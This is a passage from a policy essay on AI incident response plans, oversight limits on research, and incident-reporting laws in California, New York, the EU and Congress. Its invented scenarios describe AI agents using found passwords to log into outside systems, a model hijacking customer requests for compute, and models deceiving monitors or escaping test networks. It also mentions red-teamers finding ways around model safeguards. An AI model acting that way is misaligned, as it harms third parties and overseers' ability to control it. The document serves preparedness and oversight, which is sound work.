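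Small experiments would be very hard to detect. Scher cites an estimate that developers made about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to detect every cluster that size. But many ideas have to be tested at a larger scale to see whether they work, and those tests would be easier to detect. Scher guesses that banning the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

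### Objections to outside review

Any compulsory scheme needs a definition of restricted research, and the obvious definitions fail. For example, the invented company's detector for poisoned data was inseparable from its cheaper training method. A narrow definition would not cover the training method, while a broad one would also restrict the detector. Scher concedes that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to.

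Academics would suffer most from a broad definition, because a doctoral student may need to publish before a grant runs out, while a large company can hire lawyers and wait. Institutions may also restrict more than the law requires. In March 2026, NeurIPS barred submissions from researchers at institutions under US sanctions, then apologised and changed the policy, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. NeurIPS blamed a miscommunication with its legal team for the original policy, which went beyond its legal obligations.

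Officials also tend to classify too much, since they may be blamed for clearing a paper that helps an attacker, but few people will notice if they suppress a harmless one. Expiring restrictions and published criteria would help. De Mooy points out that export rules have long stated which encryption key lengths they cover, while the government keeps its own assessment methods secret. She proposes similar public thresholds for AI. Semafor's *View* defends some secrecy, arguing that early access to models could help the government with cyberattacks and defences. That is a reason to classify the test results, but not to keep developers and the public from knowing which models the government will test.

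Reviewers may also come to favor the companies they review, because those companies employ most of the people who understand the work and may later offer the reviewers jobs. Politicians can interfere as well. In April 2026, the White House asked the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing unit, to resign. He had started only days earlier. He had previously worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought he was asked to resign because of the administration's feud with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

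People who can withhold dangerous findings can also withhold unwelcome ones. In October 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought about 40 researchers to Arlington, Virginia, to attack several AI systems. In two days, the researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* gives the example of Meta's Llama, which provided information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The researchers also tested NIST's own guidance on AI risks and found some of its categories too vague to use.

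NIST never released the report. One participant confirms this in *unofficial publication* (2025) and hints at a political reason by noting that it was January 2025, when President Trump took office. Several people told *WIRED* that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

The political explanation rests largely on anonymous sources, and The Decoder quotes a former NIST employee who said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. Some of the report could reasonably be held back, since working attacks on Llama would help people misuse copies that Meta couldn't fix. But that doesn't justify withholding the criticism of NIST's guidance, which nobody could have used in an attack. Representatives of the companies attended the exercise and could learn from it, but other developers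 had to do without the report, even though the administration's July 2025 AI plan called for this kind of testing.

In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government implemented the new executive order. Hindustan Times reports that national security concerns and a struggle over who should evaluate models both contributed to the decision. CAISI kept testing models, but outsiders could no longer read its results.

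## What should an AI developer's response plan contain?

A response plan can follow the four stages that O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out in *Deployment corrections* (2023). They adapted the methods of computer security teams to AI models that customers use over the internet. By a deployment correction they mean any change a developer makes to a released model's availability or abilities to stop or limit harm. The stages are:

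- Prepare: work out what could go wrong, agree on triggers, and decide who may do what.
- Monitor and analyse: watch for the triggers and find out which alarms are real.
- Execute: apply a correction and tell the people who need to know.
- Recover and follow up: repair the model, decide whether to restore it, and learn from what happened.

O'Brien and colleagues give an example of a danger that appears only after release. A company raises the number of prompts customers may send each hour, without changing the model itself. Programs that run the model in a loop become practical, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government.

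Later guidance fills in parts of this outline. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) updates NIST's 2012 general guide to security incidents. Recovery usually took a day or two in 2012 but now often takes weeks or months. The new guide isn't about AI, but it is useful on authority and priorities. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers issues specific to AI systems, such as which records to keep and how to contain an agent. RAND has studied what to do if people lose control of a model altogether.

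All this advice rests mostly on expert opinion and practice in other industries. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but didn't make the top ten for importance. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

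### What the plan covers and what starts it

The plan should list the systems it covers, including unreleased models, training runs and copies that partners hold. The framework by O'Brien and colleagues covers only models whose developer still controls access, so a company that copied it unchanged would have little guidance when an internal agent misbehaved. Partners' copies are also easy to forget. If a cloud company runs its own copy of the model, the developer needs a contract requiring that company to obey a stop order.

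The plan should also include threat scenarios. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation. The outcomes it treats as unacceptable include a model undermining the company's monitoring and a model setting up unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers. A company could write a page on each scenario, describing what staff would see and what they would stop. Without scenarios, people tend to use the response they already know. After a theft of model weights, for instance, they might spend the first hours taking down the public service, which would not affect the thief's copy.

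METR's example also sets risk tiers, such as one for models that can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a human expert eight hours. A tier like this helps a company decide which safeguards it needs before using a model. It makes a poor trigger, though, because a trigger has to be something staff can observe going wrong, and a company may run such a model for months without an incident.

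In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer calls an emergency meeting if it finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes the same skills to design. After the meeting, only safety-critical customers keep the current model, and everyone else goes back to the previous one. Including the harmless organism is sensible because it lets the developer act before anyone has designed a dangerous pathogen.

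Whoever sets a numerical trigger should calculate which faults it will detect. In another of their invented cases, a model starts giving irrelevant answers to about 15 percent of requests. Only people can mark an answer as unsatisfactory, and they see only a tenth of the irrelevant answers, because the rest go to programs. The company has set the model to shut down automatically when 3 percent of answers are marked unsatisfactory. If that means 3 percent of all answers, complaints can't exceed 1.5 percent at first, and the shutdown comes only when the fault has doubled to 30 percent of requests, up to an hour later.

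If a trigger is too sensitive, staff see so many false alarms that they stop believing them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering some answers, and a high one for a shutdown.

Outsiders may notice an incident before the company does. Nelson and colleagues want every organisation to have a way to receive such reports, including claims that one of its own systems is attacking someone else's. If the only contact is a customer help desk, a warning sent on Friday night may go unread until Monday.

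If a plan doesn't specify what triggers a response, staff have to argue about whether a problem is serious enough to act on, and whoever wants the work to continue can usually find a reason to wait.

### How serious is it?

Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. They suggest ranking them by factors such as the importance of the affected system, the effect on services and data, how far an attack has progressed, and how easily the organisation can recover. An AI developer should also ask whether a model is acting on its own and whether the effects have reached anyone outside the company. Its scale might look like this:

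| Level | Example | Who decides | What staff stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One user gets past a filter, with no sign of harm | The analyst on duty | That user's account, if anything |
| 2 | Many users exploit the same weakness, or an agent breaks a rule inside a test system | The incident commander | The feature or agent at fault |
| 3 | An agent enters another organisation's system, or an intruder reaches the servers that hold model weights | The incident commander, who then tells the executives | Every system that might have the same fault |
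| 4 | Weights leave the company, a stop order fails, or lives are at risk | The incident commander, until the chief executive takes over | Whatever could add to the harm |

The response plan should include a severity scale that determines which incidents are escalated to the chief executive. The incident commander should choose the level that fits the worst plausible explanation and lower it later if the evidence allows. Nelson and colleagues warn that an organisation that looks only at the systems it knows are affected may underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere.

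Severity also differs from urgency. A theft that ended last month may be the worst incident the company has ever had, but an agent still running in someone else's network needs attention first.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of response to catastrophes that threaten a whole society. The mildest includes isolating particular systems, the next includes shutting down networks and data centres, and the last extends to power supplies and factories. A company can do little beyond the mildest, so the top level of its own response scale should include calling the government immediately.

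### Who may stop a model

The plan should name an incident commander and a deputy for every hour of the week. Under CoSAI's scheme, the commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. If nobody has that job, two people may each assume that the other has made the decision. In the same scheme, engineers carry out the shutdown, lawyers advise, and communications staff are informed. O'Brien and colleagues would also include business managers and outside experts on the response team.

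A response plan should establish who can shut a model down when senior leaders are unavailable. In the invented case of the irrelevant answers, the trouble starts at 1 a.m., and by 5 a.m. the security team works out that something has hijacked customers' requests. With the chief executive and the head of security asleep, the team's leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down without further approval. The team later discovers that the model itself hijacked the requests to get more computing power for a task a user had set.

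Nelson and colleagues note that decisions on drastic steps, such as shutting down critical services, may fall to senior leaders. They also recommend that the incident response policy state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. An AI developer should give this authority to much more junior staff, because a mistaken stop usually interrupts service for some hours, whereas a late one may allow permanent harm. The plan should let one person stop a model but require several to restart it.

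Shutting down a model can itself be dangerous if, for example, an ambulance service depends on it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that such customers agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

Some failures happen too fast for anyone to respond in time. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Automatic stops suit cases like this, where the danger is well understood and the threshold for stopping is clear, but people still need the power to act when no threshold has been crossed.

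Toyota lets any worker on its production line stop the line. An AI company could similarly let any engineer pause an internal agent, while letting fewer people withdraw a product. It should also promise not to punish anyone for stopping something in good faith, since an engineer who expects to lose a bonus will look for a reason to wait.

### From a limit on one user to full withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues sort deployment corrections into five groups. They discuss the downsides mostly in general terms, but the main downside of each group can be inferred from what it takes away.

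| Correction | Examples | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account; admit only approved customers | Innocent users lose access, and some misusers return under another name |
| Limit frequency | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of users | Heavy users slow down, and a single dangerous answer still gets out |
| Remove abilities or features | Filter answers; stop customers from training the model further; shorten the text it can handle | Some harmless work becomes impossible, and products that rely on the feature fail |
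| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications; cut the model off from the web and other tools | The company has to check what its customers are doing |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model; cut the power; destroy it | Customers' products break, revenue stops, and destruction may remove evidence |

A developer can combine corrections, for example by admitting only approved customers and switching off the model's access to other software. If it hasn't built these milder corrections beforehand, it has to choose between doing nothing and turning the whole service off, and it will probably do nothing for too long.

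A model is easiest to shut down soon after release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it had become abusive, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made up scientific claims, after three days. Few other businesses probably depended on either. A company that shuts down a model used in thousands of products faces angry customers, refunds and perhaps a claim that it has broken its promise to keep the service running.

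Competition also makes companies reluctant to withdraw a model. A company that does so loses business to less careful rivals, and dangerous users may move to them too. Managers may also think a withdrawal is pointless if an open model will have the same abilities within months. To address some of these worries, O'Brien and colleagues suggest contracts that permit emergency restrictions. They also mention shipping insurance clubs, whose members share large losses, as a way to compensate a company for withdrawing a model. Neither idea does much to address the problems posed by rivals or open models.

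Each correction should also have an end date. Nelson and colleagues distinguish between an emergency measure that must be removed within hours, a temporary one that might last two weeks, and a permanent fix. Without an end date, people can forget to remove a clumsy filter, just as they can forget to lift a restriction on a paper.

### Saving evidence and telling people

Investigators need to know what a model received, what it answered, which tools it used, which version was running, and who was using it. CoSAI stresses keeping the exact output, because a model may answer the same prompt differently later. It also recommends copying evidence, including the model's weights if necessary, before containing an incident.

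Containing an incident can conflict with preserving evidence. One of CoSAI's containment measures is to erase what a model has stored in its memory, which may be the only record of why it acted. But an agent that is still doing damage shouldn't keep running while engineers make copies. The plan can resolve this by having engineers cut the agent's connections, pause it, copy everything, and only then erase its memory or shut it down.

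Conversation records contain users' secrets, so few people should have access to them. CoSAI also warns that attackers may target AI tools used to analyse evidence. For the same reason, a company shouldn't ask the model under suspicion to summarise the records of its own conversations.

Nelson and colleagues separate four kinds of communication: coordinating the responders, notifying those affected, talking to the public, and sharing warnings with other organisations. The plan needs a name and telephone number for each, and a way for responders to talk if intruders are reading the company's messages. O'Brien and colleagues would contact safety-critical customers first. A lawyer should check the legal deadlines, which can start running before anyone understands what happened. Without this preparation, those affected may learn about the incident from the news, too late to protect themselves.

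### Restarting, reviewing and rehearsing

A developer will face pressure to restart a model almost as soon as it shuts the model down. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for redeploying a model that has shown it could cause a catastrophe, ideally with outside testers checking the repair. Sometimes the developer should scrap the model instead. The commander should write down the condition for restarting on the first day, before losses mount. Otherwise the developer will restore the service when customers are angriest, whether or not anyone has fixed the problem.

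CoSAI suggests holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident. Reviewers should look for faults in the system instead of someone to blame, and give each improvement an owner and a deadline. Nelson and colleagues add that staff should often share lessons as soon as they learn them, since recovery may take months. A company that skips the review will probably have a similar incident again, involving a different agent or intruder.

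Untested plans tend to fail for mundane reasons, such as a deputy's phone number being out of date or the engineer on duty lacking permission to cancel a password. CoSAI recommends discussing an imagined attack every quarter and running practical drills that measure how quickly staff respond. At that rate, a company that rotates through four scenarios rehearses each one only once a year. Some drills should take place at night or during a holiday, when the usual people are away.

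Discussion exercises can also show what a plan lacks. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants' priorities for crisis preparation included escalation thresholds agreed in advance.

### Four incidents that need different actions

A company cannot undo a theft of weights or a dangerous publication, but it can usually end the misuse of a hosted model or stop an agent that has exceeded its authority. Even then, some of the harm may already be permanent.

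When someone misuses a deployed model, staff can block the account, look for other users doing the same thing, and filter the kind of answer the model gave. They can relax the restrictions once they have a better fix. If a dangerous answer is already circulating, such as the pathogen design in O'Brien and colleagues' example, staff can no longer contain it, but changing the model can still prevent similar answers.

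After a theft of weights, staff must find out whether the intruder still has access. Security teams sometimes watch an intruder for a while to learn more, but Nelson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous, and it makes little sense while the intruder may still be copying weights. The company should close the route the intruder used, replace its passwords, and tell the police. It can also ask cloud companies, which know who rents their machines, to look for anyone running the stolen model on a large scale.

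The thief may also use the copy against other models. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' cases, people use a leaked model to get past the filters on another company's model faster than the company can fix them, so it has to withdraw its model completely. The developer whose model was stolen therefore needs to warn its rivals, even if it would much rather they didn't know.

If an internal model acts outside its authorisation, the company can stop it without interrupting service to customers, but finding out what it accessed or changed is harder. Engineers should check any code or training data it recently produced before using them, and treat any information it obtained outside the company as exposed. They can cancel passwords and repair altered files, but they can't undo the exposure of another organisation's data.

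A dangerous publication is the hardest incident to plan for, because the corrections a company can make to a deployed model don't apply to a paper. The company can cancel releases that would make the paper more useful, such as promised code, and ask websites to remove copies. But a sudden deletion may draw attention to the paper, so it may be better to warn defenders quietly first if few people have noticed the danger. The response team should include a member of the publication board who didn't vote for the paper, since security staff may not know the research and the people who approved the paper may be slow to see the problem.

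### When staff can't regain control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) covers incidents in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. It found no clear threshold for when such an incident should start an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' published safety frameworks. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) likewise says that policymakers lack a shared, usable definition of "loss of control".

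A company can't wait for everyone to agree on a definition of an emergency, so its plan could use crude tests that an exhausted incident commander can still apply. An incident could count as an emergency if a stop order fails, or if staff can't account for every running copy of a model within half an hour.

Somani and colleagues recommend well-defined escalation protocols, regular exercises, and rapid, flexible containment measures. They also warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. This is a good reason to set the plan's triggers at minor breaches of authority, while an ordinary stop still works. The plan should also include direct contacts at the companies that supply computing power, which may be able to turn off machines that the developer can't.

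Gruetzemacher separates accidents, such as those caused by systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases where an AI system deliberately resists control. He would use automatic circuit breakers for accidents and planned, escalating measures for deliberate resistance. In both cases he would remove the threat before relaxing containment, because otherwise the incident can resume. Staff often won't know at first which kind they face, so they should assume the worse one until they find an explanation.

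### An invented incident over three days

Suppose a company has 40 coding agents, all running on the same unreleased model. On Friday evening, an engineer asks one of them to repair a broken feed of climate data. The agent finds a former employee's password in an old project note and, without anyone's permission, uses it to log in to a university's archive at 23:25.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
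| Saturday 02:10 | The university's security officer phones the company's incident line about a strange login |
| 02:25 | The duty analyst finds the login in the agent's records. Entering another organisation's system is a written trigger, so he wakes the incident commander |
| 02:35 | She sets the severity at level 3 |
| 02:40 | She cuts off and pauses all 40 agents without asking anyone |
| 02:50 | Engineers start copying the agents' instructions, answers, tool records and working files, along with the old note |
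| 03:00 | She phones the university, confirms that the agent belongs to the company, and asks for the password to stop working |
| 04:15 | The head of security doesn't answer, but his deputy does. The deputy tells the chief executive and a lawyer |
| 05:30 | Engineers finish copying and shut the agents down |
| 07:00 | The university reports that the agent copied 312 files, nine of them containing volunteers' names and addresses |
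| 11:00 | A search of the past month's records shows that a second agent used another old password on a supplier's test server on Wednesday. The commander phones the supplier |
| 15:00 | The research director asks to restart the other 38 agents. The commander refuses and writes down the condition for restarting |
| Sunday 09:00 | Staff find 14 more outside passwords in notes that the agents could read. They remove the notes and warn the organisations that issued the passwords |
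| 14:00 | The university asks the company to delete its files. The company deletes its working copies, and both sides agree that a lawyer will keep one sealed copy until the investigation ends |
| Monday 09:00 | Engineers test the repair |
| 13:00 | A reviewer from another department checks the results |
| 15:00 | Five agents restart, without access to outside systems |
| 17:00 | The company publishes a short account that the university and the supplier have read, and sets the review for the following week |

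The hardest decision was at 02:40, when only one agent was known to have done anything wrong. The commander stopped the other 39 because they ran on the same model and could read the same notes. The second agent's login later showed that her concern was justified, but stopping them would have been right anyway, because she couldn't yet rule out that other agents were involved. The agents lost about 2,400 hours of work during the pause.

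The research director also had a reasonable case, because the search had cleared 38 agents and his team was about to miss a deadline. But the search covered only what the agents had already done, and the cause remained. The commander set four conditions. The issuers had to cancel every outside password the company had found. Agents could use only passwords issued for their current task. The block on other passwords had to pass a test, and someone who didn't work on the agents had to confirm that it passed.

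On Monday, engineers left a fake password in an old note and gave the agent the original repair job 50 times. It tried the password in six runs, and the block stopped it each time. Six attempts are too few to show that a block is reliable, so the engineers wrote a script that tried 1,000 more, all of which failed. The model's habit hadn't changed, so the company was relying entirely on the block. For that reason, it brought back only five agents and gave none of them access to outside systems.

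The commander stopped the agents half an hour after the telephone call, which is a good result for the response plan. The monitoring performed much worse. Both logins appeared in the company's records as they happened, but Wednesday's went unnoticed for more than two days because nobody had thought to set an alert for successful logins.

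## Who must be told of an incident, and how fast?

The main AI laws require developers to report serious incidents to a government, usually within days and sometimes within 24 hours. In the United States, these duties mostly apply only after someone has been hurt. If a model breaks into an organisation's systems, no AI law in California, New York or the EU clearly requires the developer to tell that organisation.

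### Three sets of rules

California's duties come from *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text is in Senate bill *S. 8828*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice published in July 2025 sets specific deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

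The table shows SB 53 as signed in September 2025, the RAISE Act as amended in March 2026, and the EU rules as first published.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from theft of or tampering with weights; death or injury from loss of control; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | The same four events | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
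| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | When it learns that its model was involved |
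| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in emergencies, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in emergencies, a suitable authority | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly summaries from 2028 | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
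| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as escaping its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

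The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the developer has released them. Developers of any size have to report incidents involving such models, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU for failing to report an incident, but only $1 million in California.

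In both states, a developer whose model weights are stolen doesn't have to report the theft until it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. That is a serious gap, because an early warning would give others time to prepare. The EU code treats theft of weights as a cybersecurity breach, which developers must report within five days.

The 24-hour rule has a similar problem. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but most kinds of critical safety incident require someone to have been hurt already. If a model were about to cause its first death, its developer could argue that the rule didn't yet apply.

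When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 engineers find strong evidence that a model has dangerously deceived its monitors, and a committee confirms it on 12 March. New York's deadline is Thursday 4 March, because the engineers already had grounds for a reasonable belief. California's SB 53 counts from when the incident was "discovered" but doesn't define the word, so the deadline could be 16 March, counting from the engineers' finding, or 27 March, counting from the committee's decision.

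### An agent that breaks in and harms no one

Suppose an AI developer tests the hacking skills of an unreleased agent on a network it believes is isolated. The agent finds a way out and enters a payroll firm's server. It looks through some folders, then leaves without changing or copying anything. The developer discovers the intrusion in its own logs the next morning.

The company probably doesn't have to report this in California. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* says that three of the law's four types of incident require that someone has already been injured or killed. A billion dollars of property damage would also be enough for one of those three, but the payroll firm hasn't suffered that either.

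That leaves deception, where the law's text is unclear. If the agent used a software flaw to get out and left honest records, it is hard to say that the agent deceived anyone. If it disguised its traffic as a routine update so that the company's monitors would ignore it, it probably did. The law exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but this test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exemption may not apply. The company would still have to decide whether the deception showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the law gives no way to measure that.

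New York uses the same definition, so the company would face the same questions with less time to answer them. The RAISE Act might not apply to the company, though, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it isn't clear whether one engineer working on the model from Manhattan would meet that test. The new office can consider additional reporting requirements when it writes its rules, which might let it clarify such cases.

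Both states might still learn of the break-in indirectly, because large developers must send them summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But neither law requires a summary to mention a particular break-in.

In the EU, who must be told and how fast depends first on whether the model is on the market. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before then, except for testing in real-world conditions. The payroll firm's server was a real-world setting, but the exception may not apply because nobody had planned a test there. The code makes the exclusion less clear, because companies that sign it agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

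If the company was instead testing a model it already sold in Europe, the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches could apply. A cyberattack can be such a breach, but it is debatable whether one that did no damage is "serious". If the agent had opened employees' payslips, the company would also have to consider whether it had broken data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

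A company with an unreleased model and no sign of deception could therefore reasonably conclude that it didn't have to tell any of the three governments.

### Should near misses stay voluntary?

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, argues that people often confuse three activities. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of findings and warnings. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is containing the incident, limiting the damage and recovering.

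After the payroll break-in, telling other developers how the agent had escaped would be information sharing by the company. Notifying a regulator would be reporting, and stopping the agent and closing the gap in the company's network would be response. The distinction is useful because a government that passes a reporting law may think it has also prepared for emergencies. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an office that receives reports also needs staff and procedures to act on them.

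The Forum wants companies to report near misses mainly through voluntary channels. It fears that if companies had to report every worrying event, important reports would be overlooked among the rest. Companies might also share less with each other if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. If a reporting deadline came before they understood the cause, they might submit unreliable accounts.

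The last objection has little force against the state laws, because both require only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers can amend the report later. A law could also answer the second objection by stating that a warning to another developer doesn't itself start the reporting period. The danger of too many reports is more serious, but it depends on how broadly the law defines a near miss.

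The six members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use it only for safety and security. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements but doesn't describe any. In May 2026 it was still exploring how to share information with governments. A member could therefore tell nobody about the payroll break-in, or tell five competitors without any public official hearing of it.

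The members also have a stake in the outcome, because they would have to file the compulsory reports. That is a reason not to leave the definition of a near miss to them, though their arguments may still be right.

### The case for telling a government within a day

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes compulsory reporting that includes near misses. Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides his scheme into three phases:

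1. Preparation. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model doesn't pose certain extreme threats. An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in that case.
2. Rapid response. The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. If necessary, the agency coordinates an emergency effort to contain it.
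3. Hardening defences. The agency can investigate the cause, with access to the model and the developer's documents. It can then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help someone without security training attack the electricity grid. If it then finds the model helping a user carry out such an attack, it has to report this even if no outage results.

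Ortega supports this with rules from other dangerous industries. In 2024, an American nuclear plant notified its regulator because a structure that would help contain radiation after a meltdown had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody comes close to falling ill. Such an escape is fairly similar to an AI agent getting out of its test network.

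But Ortega's scheme covers only publicly deployed models, so it would also miss the payroll break-in. He notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use too. He admits that his definition rewards a developer for making as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency check each case before release.

He doesn't settle how much evidence is needed to "weaken" a claim. If a case included the claim that a filter blocked requests for attack code, every user who got past it might count as an incident. A popular service could produce thousands of these, the kind of volume that the Frontier Model Forum fears.

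A short list of near misses that must be reported would avoid most of this problem. It could include a model entering an outside system without permission, a model leaving its test network, a failed order to stop a model, and a theft of model weights. Staff can recognise these events without predicting what harm might follow, and they should be rare enough for officials to read every report. Less clear-cut problems could be reported voluntarily. American aviation already combines the two approaches. Operators must report accidents and certain incidents, while a confidential programme run by NASA since 1976 takes voluntary reports of other safety concerns.

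Early notice is useful even when a break-in turns out to be harmless, because the company often can't know that on the first day. In the invented incident with the 40 coding agents, staff found the second break-in almost nine hours after the first alarm. Early notice is also useful because other developers may have the same fault in their test networks.

Strengthening the rules after an incident can take much longer than reporting it. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the American regulator began a research programme that led to new fire safety rules in 1980. An AI agency that took five years would be writing rules for obsolete models, so it would need the power to issue temporary rules.

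### Telling those who were harmed

Neither state law requires the company to tell the payroll firm anything. Even the 24-hour notice goes to an authority, and the firm couldn't get a copy through a public records request. Officials may pass reports to other parts of government, but the laws don't require them to warn victims. Under the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models, reports also go to authorities.

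Data protection law only partly fills this gap. Under EU law, an organisation that controls personal data must normally tell a regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach. It must also tell the people affected if the breach puts them at high risk. In this example, these duties fall first on the payroll firm, which can't act until it knows about the breach. If the developer says nothing, the firm's employees and customers may not find out either. Even a national government can depend on a developer for this information, as the delay in notifying Australia showed after agents targeted one of its government websites in 2026.

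A developer may hesitate to warn a victim because the warning could invite a lawsuit or turn out to be wrong, but the first message can be short and private. It needs to give the time of the intrusion, the server and account involved, anything the victim should switch off, and a telephone number. A law could require the developer to send this message within 24 hours of identifying the victim, unless the police ask for a delay.

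Individuals are harder to reach than companies. A developer may have no way to contact someone hurt by a scam that a user ran with its model. If the model has open weights, the developer may not even know the scam happened. A public warning is then the only practical option, and it works only if it gives enough detail for people to tell whether they are affected.

### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

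Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would order the company to act rather than operate a switch themselves. The order would be proportionate to the danger, perhaps starting with a limit on users or computing power. Possible triggers include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify, a much lower threshold than the states' definition of catastrophe.

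After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and notify affected users where possible. "Users" would presumably mean the customers who lose the service, which wouldn't help the payroll firm. Eastern Eye's *US lawmakers want the power to pull the plug* says the bill would also make companies report serious AI failures, but mentions no deadline. If Congress passed a reporting rule at least as strict as the states' own, California and New York could let developers follow the federal rule instead, though New York would still want copies of the reports.

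Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to act quickly enough to stop this kind of intrusion. He also feared that companies would do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety. His first point is a good argument against relying on the government's order, but a weaker one against making companies build the controls, which they could use without waiting for an order.

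The bill's scope may be a bigger problem. According to Anadolu Agency, it covers only companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The bill might not cover a model that a company used only internally, although OpenAI has said that an internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Frazier (2026) wrote on 20 October, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, that it was still dangerously unclear who would trigger such switches, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified.

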